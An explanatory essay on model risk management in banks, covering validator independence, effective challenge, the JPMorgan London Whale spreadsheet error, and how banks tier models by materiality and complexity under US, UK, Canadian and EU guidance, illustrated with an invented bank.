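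*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) provides the best-known evidence in favor of strong risk departments. It scored US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010 on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced the risk committee's directors were. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses, and better profits and share returns.

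A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may appear to reduce risk when the board's caution is the cause. The score also combines independence with rank and pay, and rank might account for most of the result. The outcome was the risk of the whole company, which depends on much besides its models. The study gives some reason to want a strong risk function, but it provides little evidence about whether validators who sit near the developers would find fewer errors than validators in another building.

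### The case against separation

Reviewers in a separate department know less about the data than the model's developers do. Northmere's developers have worked with the loan data for a year and know, for example, that a change in the application form made one income field unreliable for several months. A validator starts with a document and may have a few weeks. If she misses the problem with that field, a reviewer inside the lending business who knew the data better might have been more useful, even if biased.

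Banks can recover part of this knowledge without giving up the separation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC accepted that developers and users may do some validation work best, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and does further work. Northmere's developers could run the long tests while the validators choose which tests to run, repeat a few and add some that the developers did not expect, though the validators would still need a developer willing to mention the income field.

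Model owners can also gain undue influence over reviewers in a separate department. Validators meet the same developers regularly, hope for promotion in the same bank, and may later want a job in the better-paid business. In 2012 a formally independent review group at JPMorgan approved a flawed trading-risk model that the trading side was pressing for. Putting the reviewers under the owner's control would probably not have made them bolder, so such cases support adding safeguards to separation rather than abandoning it. Northmere could rotate validators between businesses and keep the head of lending out of decisions about their pay.

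*Changing Banking for Good*, the 2013 report of the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the three lines of defense had created a misplaced sense of security. Parliament had set up the commission after the scandal over rigged interest rates. The report found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. It also found that much of the work had turned into following procedures without using judgment.

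Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in a paper on a "four lines of defence model" for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, listed several weaknesses: banks rewarded people in the first line for taking risks, second-line teams often lacked independence, skills or both, and internal auditors' assessments of risk could be subjective. They proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line that works closely with internal audit.

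These critics mostly object to separation that exists only on paper. A bank with this problem needs to make its second line more independent or, if the line lacks status, appoint a stronger head. Adding a fourth line is a less convincing remedy because it gives the other three another group to rely on.

That reliance is the part of the complaint that better staffing does not answer. As an invented example, suppose a careful check by the business would catch 80% of serious errors, and a careful check by validators would catch 80% of the rest. Together they would catch 96%. If each side relaxes because the other exists, and catches only half of the serious errors that reach it, the total falls to 75%, less than one careful check would catch alone. It matters that owners stay responsible after approval because an owner who expects to answer for the losses has less reason to relax.

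There is a strong case for keeping reviewers independent of the model owner's targets, and a separate department is the simplest way to do that. It may not always be necessary, since a small bank might manage with a reviewer from another business line if someone senior protects the reviewer's pay and access to the data.

### What supervisors ask for

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked for "a degree of independence" from model development and use, but stopped short of requiring a separate department. They added that independence "is not an end in itself". Separate reporting lines could support it, but banks should judge it by what reviewers did and what resulted. The signs of good review were clear documents, problems found by objective people, and managers who acted on those problems. The agencies still leaned toward separation. They linked greater separation from developers to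 stronger incentives to challenge models, and said validators should generally have no stake in the result.

In the 2026 text, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Their definition of effective challenge still calls for people with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but they do not define "sufficient". They mention conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between the groups that develop and validate models. They removed the earlier advice on validators' pay and the warning that users seldom question results that favor them.

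The two texts differ less than the new sentence about structure suggests, because both treat independence as a means to objective review. The 2026 version gives banks more freedom in how to achieve that. It also stops banks from citing a separate validation department as proof of quality when the department's reports are superficial.

The 2026 guidance would not prevent Northmere from moving its validators under a chief data officer who also managed the developers. But the bank would have to explain how a validator could safely report to her boss that a model built by his developers was bad, and the most convincing evidence would be a record of rejected or altered models. A bank of Northmere's size must also consider the OCC's heightened standards, which are enforceable and still call for an independent risk management function.

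Britain's PRA is firmer and makes independent model validation one of the five principles of SS1/23. It sets expectations for validators' reporting lines, incentives and past involvement with the model, and it makes model owners responsible for giving validators access to information. Canada's OSFI also expects reviewers to be independent of developers under Guideline E-23, but it lets each institution decide more about how to organize the review, in proportion to its size and risks.

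The European Union's independence rules go furthest, though only for capital models. Article 190 of its Capital Requirements Regulation requires a credit risk control unit that is independent of the people who make or renew loans and reports directly to senior management. This unit helps design the bank's rating models as well as validate them, so the law partly separates even model development from the lending business. At Northmere, by contrast, the developers work for the head of lending.

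The control unit's own models also need checking. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models addresses this by asking for validators who are separate from the developers, with more separation at larger and more complex banks. The arrangements range from different people in the same unit to separate units under different senior managers. A bank that operates in both Europe and the United States will probably build its validation team to the European standard, since that also satisfies the American one.

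### How banks arrange it in practice

The most recent figures come from an annual survey of institutions on model risk management, run by the Model Validation Consortium of the ProSight Financial Association, a trade body for US financial firms. ProSight (2026) ran its latest survey before the April guidance appeared, so the answers describe practice under the 2011 text. The published summary gives percentages but not the number of respondents.

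In 89% of institutions, the model risk team reports to an independent control group such as risk management. These teams seem to be moving down a level. The share reporting to the chief risk officer or a deputy fell from 61% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, while the share under the head of enterprise risk management rose from 27% to 31% and the share under the head of operational risk rose from 5% to 9%. All these posts are outside the business that owns the models, but a validator under the head of operational risk may be more reporting levels away from the chief executive.

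The fall from 61% to 54% may be due to chance. If the two surveys were separate random samples, each would need roughly 380 respondents to clearly distinguish a fall of that size from chance. The Risk Management Association's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), an earlier edition of the same survey, warned that sampling might explain one of the year-on-year declines it reported. The 89% figure is more reliable, because even a fairly small sample would show that a large majority of the responding institutions use this arrangement.

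Only 54% of respondents to a ProSight survey said their institution does very well or extremely well at understanding why the independence of model risk management matters. Many banks therefore have a separate reporting line but, in their own staff's opinion, do not firmly understand its purpose. The people who answer such a survey often work in model risk and may be inclined to feel undervalued, but they are also the most likely to know whether a lending executive has pressured them.

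## Effective challenge: expertise and the power to change a model

An independent reviewer can criticize a model without fear of its owner, but she may not understand the model, or the bank may not act on her findings. US supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for review that avoids both problems.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC defined effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and other agencies define it as critical analysis by "objective experts who evaluate model risk and effect appropriate changes", at any stage from development to monitoring. Under either definition, even an accurate critique of a bad model is not effective challenge if the bank keeps using the model unchanged.

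The agencies also changed their list of what challenge depends on. As Orrick points out, it was incentives, competence and influence, and is now expertise, independence, and organizational standing and influence. Expertise means much the same as competence, but independence is narrower than incentives. A Northmere validator who earns a fixed salary and reports outside the lending business is independent, yet she may have no reason to spend a third day on an odd result when two days would satisfy her boss. The 2011 text addressed this with advice on pay and on a culture that encourages questioning, but the agencies dropped that advice in 2026.

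### Validation, peer review, approval and audit

Validation is the main way to challenge a model, but not the only one. If a validator asks at the design stage why Northmere needs 200 inputs, and the developers drop half of them, she has challenged the model months before there is anything to validate. A bank can also validate a model without challenging it, by running every test in its manual and accepting whatever explanation the developers give for bad results.

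In a peer review, another developer reads the code. That developer may understand it better than any validator, but works for the same boss and can't stop the model from going live. A committee can approve a model that nobody has examined closely. Internal auditors check whether challenge takes place. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked auditors to evaluate the objectivity, competence and standing of the main people doing validation, which are the qualities that effective challenge requires. The 2026 guidance keeps audit's general role but omits that instruction.

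### Closing the gap in expertise

Northmere's validator has a few weeks to learn what the developers learned about the loan model in a year. Many of the developers' choices show only in the code, including how they filled in missing values, which settings they tried and dropped, and which records they excluded.

Suppose one input is the number of phone calls between the bank and the customer in the past 90 days, which the model document lists under the harmless-sounding name "customer contact". In the training records, the count for some borrowers includes calls that the collections department made after they stopped paying. The model appears to predict default very well because the count in effect reveals who defaulted. New applicants have received no such calls, so the input is useless for them.

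To find this fault, a validator needs the code and the raw records to compare the dates of the calls with the dates of the missed payments. She also needs to know how a collections department works. The 2011 guidance called for validators with technical skill and significant familiarity with the business that uses the model. The 2026 guidance mentions only technical knowledge and modeling expertise. This seems a loss, since a capable programmer with no lending experience could easily overlook those phone calls.

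The validator can also catch up by building a challenger model, perhaps a regression with 15 inputs fitted to the same data. If the trees place 62% of eventual defaulters in the riskiest fifth of applicants and the regression places 60% there, the head of personal lending has to explain why two percentage points justify 185 more inputs. The validator also learns a good deal by building the challenger, because she runs into the same awkward records the developers did. But a challenger trained on the same flawed data can share the flaw. If she included the phone calls in her regression, both models would look excellent. The agencies warned in 2011 that a close match between a model and its benchmark can give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

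Banks can also hire validators from development teams. A former developer knows where people take shortcuts near a deadline, but she may be too used to her old team's habits to question them. Consultants can supply skills the bank lacks, but they need time to learn its data. The 2011 guidance called for someone inside the bank who could understand and evaluate the consultants' results, so the bank still needed some expertise of its own.

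### The forms of power

A reviewer's strongest power is a veto, which keeps a model out of use until someone fixes it. A milder power is conditional approval. Northmere's validators might allow the loan model only for salaried applicants, or only for loans under $10,000, until the developers repair it. If the owner disagrees, the validators can take the dispute to a committee of senior executives. In a few banks, the head of validation can also go directly to the board when she believes the committee has made a dangerous decision.

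Each of these can fail. A veto on a fraud model may leave the bank with an older model that catches less fraud, so reviewers hesitate to use the veto for anything but a glaring fault. Conditional approval has little effect if nobody checks the conditions. A committee may include other business heads who have their own models awaiting approval and don't want to set a strict precedent. A validator who goes over her superiors' heads to the board still has to work with them afterwards.

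The effectiveness of formal powers also depends on who holds them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC said influence comes from three sources: explicit authority, stature within the organization, and support from higher management. They wanted validators to have the authority to challenge developers and escalate problems, and the executive above the validators to have enough stature to get those problems fixed. They also said control staff should be able to restrict a model's use. The 2026 guidance shortens all this to "organizational standing and influence".

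A veto that nobody has ever used is hard to interpret. Developers may fear it and fix their models before submitting them, or validators may not dare to use it. Luck could also explain it. If Northmere reviews 40 models and each has a 5% chance of deserving refusal, there is a 13% chance that none does. Records of what happened before the formal decision are more informative than the lack of vetoes. If developers withdrew six models after early questions from validators, the veto was probably working even though nobody used it.

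### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare funds, made the trades. Other traders called the man behind the positions the "London Whale" because he held so many of them. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D* (Metrick, 2019) reports that, according to the bank's own task force, senior managers watched the office less closely than the businesses that dealt with clients, even though it managed $350 billion.

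The bank limited the office's risk partly through value at risk, here the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit four days in a row, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019). It could get back under the limit by reducing its positions or by measuring their risk differently. On 30 January it switched to a new model, and its value at risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a March 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

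The office had been working on the new model since the previous year, because its staff thought the old one overstated their risk. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) describes the developer as a London-based mathematician who had worked for a company that built analytical models. According to the task force's final report of January 2013, he had never built a value-at-risk model before and did not get the help he asked for.

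JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, had to approve the model. It concentrated on the method and on test results that the office supplied. It asked for only a limited comparison of the model's estimates with actual losses, and did not analyze the results closely enough. It noticed that staff calculated the figure by hand, copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to the next, and it called the process error-prone. It approved the model anyway, with an action plan for the office to automate the calculation. The office never did. The task force found that the group had no basis for expecting the office to automate it in time, and that neither the group nor the office's risk managers checked whether it had.

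The task force also found some evidence that the group rushed its review because the investment office was pressing for approval, and that this may have made the group more willing to overlook these operational problems.

In early May, after the losses had grown, the bank looked at the model again and found several errors. One was in a formula that measured how much a rate had changed. The New Statesman (2013) quotes the task force's explanation that, after subtracting the old rate from the new one, the spreadsheet "divided by their sum instead of their average". If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the correct answer is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the mistake halved every change the formula calculated and made the market look half as volatile.

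The task force thought this had probably lowered the value at risk but could not tell by how much, since the error may not have affected every position. It also could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. The bank went back to the old model, and on 10 May it corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The Senate subcommittee found that the derivatives portfolio had tripled during that quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The new model had removed a warning that had just been triggered, though it did not cause anyone to buy those positions.

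Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation", according to International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*. That describes the spreadsheet fairly, but the review itself also failed in several ways.

The developer was mostly the one who lacked expertise. The reviewers knew enough to see that the manual process was dangerous, but they weren't curious about the result. The office's reported risk had halved overnight because of a change in arithmetic, and somebody should have run both models on the same positions and explained the difference. Comparing the reported risk with actual losses would also have helped. If daily results follow a bell curve and the reported value at risk is half what it should be, losses exceed it about one day in five instead of one in twenty, which means about 12 breaches in 60 trading days where the bank expected three.

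The reviewers were independent on the organization chart, but much of their evidence came from the office that wanted a lower risk estimate. The office's own risk managers were in a weaker position, and some told the task force they did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices. The office also escalated problems poorly in the first quarter, according to JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012).

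The reviewers' lack of standing did the most damage, because they had found and documented a real problem. They could have withheld approval until the office automated the calculation, or approved the model for a month and then withdrawn it. Instead they accepted a promise from a powerful business that was over its limit and in a hurry.

### Whether the 2026 wording would have helped

A Model Review Group with the standing "to effect any change", a phrase from the 2026 definition, would presumably have insisted on the automation. But the 2011 guidance was already nine months old when JPMorgan approved the model, and it was more specific than its successor on the points relevant here. The agencies said banks should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were resolved. They singled out user-built spreadsheets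 as "particularly prone to model risk". They also told banks to test an adjusted model in parallel with the original, against actual results, before replacing the original.

The 2026 text omits all three of those passages. It mentions spreadsheets only to exclude simple arithmetic from the definition of a model. A value-at-risk calculation would still count as a model because it rests on statistical theory, but a careless bank might have its validators check the theory and leave the arithmetic to someone else. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies also now let banks use a model before validation is complete if they have an "urgent business need" and suitable controls, and an office over its risk limit would have claimed such a need.

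JPMorgan missed the error even though the old wording described almost exactly what the bank should have done, so the new wording would probably not have led the bank to catch it either. Catching the error required someone willing to delay the model.

### Telling real challenge from ritual

A supervisor or board member can't sit in on every review, so they have to judge from records how effective the challenge is. The number of findings, the weaknesses that reviewers record, can be misleading. A team that raises 30 findings in a year, 28 of them about missing documents, may have achieved less than a team that raises four, one of which stops Northmere from using its loan model on self-employed applicants. A team may also raise few findings because the developers are good.

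Counting only the serious findings helps if there is no limit on their number. The actuarial paper *Model Risk* suggests that boards track measures such as the number of high-risk findings and how long repairs are overdue, with a limit on each. These are reasonable measures of a company's risk, but they can backfire when used to judge reviewers. A validator who records one more serious finding may push the bank over its limit, which gives her colleagues a reason to ask whether she could rate it "moderate" instead.

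In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or its use. This is better evidence, because it shows that reviewers' objections had an effect, but it can still mislead. Developers who know that reviewers like to change something may leave an easy fault for them to find. Reviewers may settle for a crude safety margin, such as raising every default estimate by 10%, which changes the model's output without fixing the flaw. The agencies warned that conservatism is not "an excuse to avoid improving models". Refusals are also weak evidence if the bank refuses only models whose owners had already lost interest in them.

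Errors found after a review show what the reviewers missed, so they seem the most direct test of it, but they are found late and only if someone is looking. AXA Rosenberg's coding error went unnoticed for 26 months, and the firm's record looked clean throughout. A bank with excellent monitoring will find more missed errors than a bank with none. The review may also not be to blame. At JPMorgan, nobody could say whether the faulty formula was in the spreadsheet when the Model Review Group approved the model.

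A bank can get a quicker estimate of how many errors its reviewers miss by having two people review the same model separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first finds ten errors, the second finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first one's ten, or 40%, so a rough guess is that her eight errors are 40% of the total. The total would then be 20, and since the two reviewers found 14 between them, they missed six. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number missed is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to overlook the same difficult errors. Few banks could afford to duplicate reviews often.

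An outsider can perhaps best judge whether challenge is effective by choosing a few models whose owners badly wanted approval and following each one from the first draft to the present. The useful questions are what the reviewer calculated herself, what the owner resisted, and who gave way. It is important to continue past the approval date because early records can mislead. JPMorgan's file would have shown a written warning and an action plan, which look like signs of healthy challenge. Only someone who asked about the automation some weeks later would have learned that the challenge was not healthy.

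Some bankers say that supervisors encouraged ritual. *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, quotes one who complains of "a tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance", with people producing a lot of reports and paperwork. The complaint is plausible, even though bankers have an interest in lighter supervision. An examiner can check in an afternoon whether a report exists, but may need weeks to find out whether it is any good. Clear documentation is also the easiest to produce on demand of the signs of good review in the 2011 guidance. Still, reviewers need documents to learn what earlier reviewers knew. JPMorgan's reviewers needed someone to follow up on what they had written, and reducing paperwork would not have solved that problem.

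### Reviewers as advisers

*From gatekeeper to coach*, also from Risk.net, describes model risk teams trying to change their role while coping with cuts in resources, AI models and diverging regulation. It opens with a model risk manager at a large bank that had moved its credit decisions to opaque machine-learning models. Fair-lending rules require the bank to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down, and the manager asked an uncomfortable question about this requirement.

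A question like that is far more useful at the start of development. If Northmere's validator asks in the first month how the bank will explain refusals, the developers can choose a method that allows for it. If she waits until they have done a year's work, they may have to start again, and everyone will be looking for a reason not to. The 2026 definition supports early involvement because it extends challenge to development.

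An adviser runs the same risk as a validator who helps with a repair, but for the whole design. After a year of meetings, the developers will also feel, with some justification, that she has already approved the model. A colleague could do the final review, with a record of her advice so that he can disagree with it, but a team that turned to coaching because of budget cuts is unlikely to have anyone to spare. If the bank keeps the coaching and drops that separate review, it saves money but no longer has an independent reviewer deciding whether the model can be used.

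## How the depth of review rises with the importance of the model

A thorough review of Northmere's loan model, one that covers the code and the raw records and uses a challenger model, might take two validators six weeks. No bank has the staff to do that for every model, and most models don't need it. Banks therefore sort their models into tiers, with Tier 1 the highest, which set how closely and how often reviewers examine each model. If a bank sorts its models badly, even expert and independent validators will spend their time on the wrong ones.

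### How supervisors measure importance

In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies start with a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can often measure it in money, for example by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and assessing it takes judgment. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks.

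A model's inherent risk comes from its complexity, assumptions and data, and is separate from its materiality. The agencies consider inherent risk "in the context of model materiality" but give no formula, and they do not ask banks to use tiers. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, based on its exposure and purpose, it needs to do little more than keep the model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

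Britain's PRA does expect banks to tier their models, using one scheme for the whole firm that gives every model a materiality rating and a complexity rating. Materiality covers the model's purpose and size. A bank can measure size by the number of customers as well as by money, which matters for a model that handles a million small accounts. Complexity covers roughly what the US agencies call inherent risk, plus how widely the bank uses the model. For newer techniques, a bank may also consider how hard the model is to explain and whether it could be biased. The PRA also wants the tier to reflect how extensively developers tested the model against challenger models, so a model with less of this testing may need a deeper review.

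Seven of the 26 respondents to the PRA's consultation called the tiering proposals too prescriptive and warned that the number of factors would make a scheme hard to understand. The PRA still expects each firm to measure complexity in some way, but lets it choose the factors. Since April 2026 the scheme has also covered the models that banks within its scope use for stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe recession. In *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, Lagan advises banks to put these models in the same inventory and tiers as their capital models.

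Canada's OSFI asks for a single rating that combines a model's weaknesses with its materiality. Its suggested factors include the growth of the portfolio, the model's autonomy and its effects on customers. OSFI calls the result "inherent" model risk, but inherent risk in the US guidance excludes materiality. A bank that operates in both countries should define the term on the first page of its policy.

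OSFI does not expect residual risk, the risk left over after controls, to drive the oversight of a model. This is sensible, because if good controls lowered a model's rating, the bank would then relax those controls.

The depth of review also depends on the institution. The PRA accepts much simpler criteria from a firm with few or simple models. In the United States, the OCC announced in October 2025 that it would not subject community banks, those with up to $30 billion in assets, to prescriptive examinations of model validation. ProSight's *OCC Actions on Community Bank Supervision Offer a Moment for Risk Reflections* quotes the head of model risk at one such bank, who thought the announcement only formalized what examiners already did.

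### Scorecards and decision trees

Banks mostly use one of two methods to turn these factors into a tier. A scorecard gives a model points for each factor, multiplies them by weights and adds them up. A decision tree works like the trees in Northmere's loan model, except that the answers lead to a tier.

PwC's *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2025) gives an example scorecard that weights use at 40%, exposure at 30% and complexity at 30%. A model gets one point for use if it supports regulatory or financial reporting, one to three points for exposure, and up to one point for complexity. After weighting, PwC's sample model scores 0.4 for use, 0.9 for exposure and 0.24 for complexity. The total of 1.54, out of a possible 1.6, puts it in the high tier.

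Weights like these can mislead. Exposure and complexity both count for 30%, but exposure can add 0.9 to the total and complexity only 0.3, because their points run on different scales. Use has the largest weight but can add only 0.4, and the question about AI is worth 0.06. A bank that adopts a scorecard should run a few familiar models through it to check whether the factors affect the total as much as intended.

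The first question in Northmere's decision tree might be whether a model helps the bank meet a legal duty. If it does, the model goes into tier 1. If not, the next question is whether the model affects more than $1 billion of business, and so on. A tree is easier to explain than a scorecard and probably harder for a model owner to negotiate, because she has to dispute a particular answer. With a scorecard, she can argue for slightly fewer points on several factors, and each request may sound reasonable.

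Both methods have cut-offs, so two nearly identical models can fall into different tiers. Reviewers should look closely at models just below a cut-off. If Northmere has five models that each affect between $900 million and $1 billion, and none slightly above, someone may be adjusting the figures to keep them under the line. An owner could also divide a $1.2 billion portfolio between two models so that each stays under it.

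### Three models scored from 1 to 3

Suppose Northmere scores three of its models on each factor, with 3 the highest score. The bank uses the loan model, which covers a $4 billion portfolio, to manage one of its main risks. The second model flags possible money laundering in a small foreign-transfer business, which the law requires the bank to monitor. The third, a neural network (a layered model with many thousands of adjustable numbers), chooses which customers receive a marketing letter about savings accounts.

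| Model | Exposure | Purpose | Inherent risk | Average of exposure and purpose | Higher of exposure and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Money-laundering alerts | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Marketing | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the two scores ranks the alert model in the middle, because the legal duty is important but the transfer business is small. That ranking is too low, since the penalty for missing laundered money can far exceed the fees on the transfers. Taking the higher score instead ranks the alert model at the top, beside the loan model.

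The second method fits the US guidance better than averaging does, because the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies call for more rigorous oversight of models that are highly material "either through model exposure or purpose". The agencies do not forbid averaging, and they leave some room for it by stating that purpose "together with" exposure determines materiality.

Taking the higher score fills the top tier quickly. Of the nine possible combinations of exposure and purpose, five reach the top tier under this rule, but only three do under averaging, even if the bank rounds 2.5 up to 3. A bank that chooses the stricter rule has to give scores of 3 sparingly, or the top tier will be too large to review properly.

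The marketing model shows why complexity alone should not set the tier. It has an inherent risk of 3, so if Northmere took the highest of all three scores, the model would join the loan model in tier 1. Suppose the marketing model chooses who receives 60,000 letters that cost 80 cents each. If its estimates were worthless, the bank would waste $48,000 and lose some sales. Twelve weeks of a validator's time, at $4,000 a week, would cost another $48,000. By contrast, an error of one percentage point in the loan model could cost $40 million.

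Averaging all three scores does not solve the problem. The marketing model would score 1.67 and the alert model 2, so both would round to 2 and fall in the middle tier.

A better approach is to let materiality set the tier and let inherent risk raise it only for models that already matter. A neural network with a materiality of 2 would move up to tier 1, while the marketing model would stay in the lowest tier. Inherent risk can also guide the choice of tests within a tier, since a reviewer with two weeks should test a neural network differently from a regression.

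The marketing model's low score for purpose depends on the product being marketed. If the letters offered cheap credit, the model could systematically exclude people protected by anti-discrimination law. Under OSFI's factors, the effects on customers and the regulatory risk would then raise its rating. A simple regression that chose the same people should get the same increase, because it could do the same harm.

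### Who assigns the tier and who may overrule it

Under SS1/23 the model owner is accountable for making sure the model is in the correct tier. She knows the most about how the model is used, but she has the most to gain from a low tier, which brings a shorter review and fewer demands on her developers. The PRA therefore expects someone independent to reassess the tier, and the information used to assign it, at every validation. The PRA lets each bank set its own policy for approving tiers.

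OSFI suggests a similar sequence. A new model gets a provisional rating, the reviewer confirms or challenges it, and the model's approver affirms it, in effect making the final decision. The US agencies do not discuss who decides. A sensible rule for any bank is to keep a disputed model in the higher tier until the dispute is over, so that the owner gains nothing by prolonging it.

If validators check a model's tier only when they validate the model, one that starts in too low a tier may wait five years for correction. A bank can catch such errors sooner by having the model risk team check a sample of low-tier models every year. The PRA also expects an informed party to review the tiering scheme as a whole from time to time.

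Slides from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) report that supervisors found firms whose model inventories did not match their own tiering policies. In their example, the policy rated every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but the inventory listed some as low. The slides do not give the number of firms or the cause, so this may have been carelessness rather than owners pushing for lower tiers. Inventory software could catch such errors by rejecting entries that conflict with the policy.

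### What each tier buys

OSFI gives the fullest list of what the rating should determine. It includes the scope, intensity and frequency of review and monitoring, the amount of documentation, how senior the model's approver must be, and how soon the bank reassesses the rating. The rating and the reviewer's results also help determine limits on the model's use. Northmere might apply this as follows.

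| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of tests | Full tests of data, code and results, with a challenger model | Tests of the main assumptions and results | Short check of data, calculation and actual use |
| Full validation | Every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 5 years |
| Monitoring report | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
| Approval | Committee of senior executives | Head of model risk | Manager in the model risk team |

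Requiring senior approval may be as valuable as the extra tests. An executive who has to sign off on a tier 1 model is likely to ask what happens if it fails, and can refuse a powerful business unit when a junior manager could not.

A model's review should depend on more than its tier. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say the timing of validation also depends on how often and how much a model changes. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned that checking performance every six months may be too slow for a machine-learning model that recalibrates itself. A tier 3 model that retrains every week could need more frequent monitoring than a tier 1 regression that has not changed for a year.

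### What banks report doing

In surveys of banks, a validation is a full set of tests, and a review is a shorter check that the last validation still holds. In the 2025 survey by ProSight, 57% of institutions with three tiers fully validated their tier 1 models every two years, and 63% also reviewed them every year. For tier 2, 52% validated every three years, and for tier 3, 37% validated every five years. Northmere's intervals are therefore the most common ones, though most banks do not validate their tier 3 models every five years.

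In the 2026 survey, ProSight similarly found that about three in four institutions fully validate tier 1 models at least every two years, and that more than 75% review them annually. More than half also review models in each lower tier every 12 months. These reviews seem to have some effect, since 68% of respondents said that a review sometimes leads to a new validation.

ProSight describes how institutions treat lowest-tier models in two ways. In one passage, it reports that nearly a third do not validate these models on a fixed schedule and appear to wait for a change in the model. In another, it reports that about 30% do not validate them at all. The difference matters because a bank that waits for changes will still examine a model if someone notices that its data or use has changed.

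Some European banks are moving in the same direction. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that they are replacing periodic validation of lower-tier models with validation triggered by an event, such as a fall in performance.

Deloitte's *2025 EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) covered 87 banks and 49 insurers in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) reports that the banks validated 39% of their models every year, 35% every two or three years, and the rest every five years, once or never. The annual share looks high compared with the American figures. EU rules require annual validation of capital models, which may explain part of the difference, and some banks may have counted shorter reviews as validations.

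Small banks in the Deloitte survey had an average of 58 models, medium-sized banks 132 and large banks 365. Those averages exclude the largest inventories, one of which held 3,774 models. Banks also define "model" differently, so one may count a credit rating system as a single model while another may count each of its parts.

Deloitte found that 83% of banks used the same tiering for financial-crime models as for the rest of their inventory. A scheme based mainly on portfolio size will underrate these models, just as averaging underrates Northmere's alert model. The idea of tiers has also spread beyond conventional models. For example, guidance from the OCC (2026) gives examiners illustrative risk tiers for AI agents.

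In a PwC survey from late 2024, 82% of the 65 institutions that responded used tiers. Of those, 70% assigned tiers with decision trees, 26% with scorecards and 4% with a matrix, while 96% considered materiality and 79% considered complexity. PwC reports that 79% of respondents used tiers to decide how often to validate and 74% to decide how much to test, but only 42% used them to decide how a model gets approved. PwC found its respondents through its own contacts, and the largest identified group was in South America, so the figures are at best a rough guide to practice in US banks.

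### How many validators a bank needs

An invented bank, larger than Northmere, has 400 models. It validates them at the same intervals as Northmere and spends 12 weeks of staff time on each validation in tier 1, 6 in tier 2 and 2 in tier 3.

| Tier | Models | Validated every | Validations a year | Weeks each | Staff-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 years | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| 2 | 140 | 3 years | 47 | 6 | 280 |
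| 3 | 200 | 5 years | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Total | 400 | | 117 | | 720 |

If each validator can spend 40 weeks a year on this work, the bank needs 18 of them. Validating all 400 models to the tier 1 standard would take 2,400 staff-weeks a year, or 60 validators.

The total leaves out the first validation of new models, which is usually more detailed than later ones, and checks on changes to existing models. It also leaves out annual reviews. If the bank spends half a staff-week reviewing each of the 160 tier 3 models that it does not validate in a given year, those reviews take 80 staff-weeks, as much as validating the other 40.

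The table helps answer the complaint that banks spend too much effort on minor models. Firms told OSFI that validating hundreds of models would be onerous and asked how often they had to do it. OSFI declined to set a frequency, saying the rating should determine it. At the invented bank, tier 3 accounts for a third of the validations but only a ninth of the effort, so counting reports would greatly overstate the time the team spends on minor models.

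The complaint is more convincing for annual reviews, which many banks carry out in every tier. In half a week, a reviewer can fill in a form but may not have time to find problems with the model. A bank could replace the tier 3 reviews with automatic alerts and use the time it saves to check whether each model is in the right tier.

The boundary between tiers 1 and 2 affects workload much more. A tier 1 model takes six staff-weeks a year on average, a tier 2 model takes two, and a tier 3 model takes less than half a week. Moving 20 models from tier 1 to tier 2 would save 80 staff-weeks, the same as skipping validation of all 200 tier 3 models. A short-staffed validation team therefore has its own reason to accept an owner's argument for a lower tier, and the independent check on tiers may fail when both sides want the same answer.

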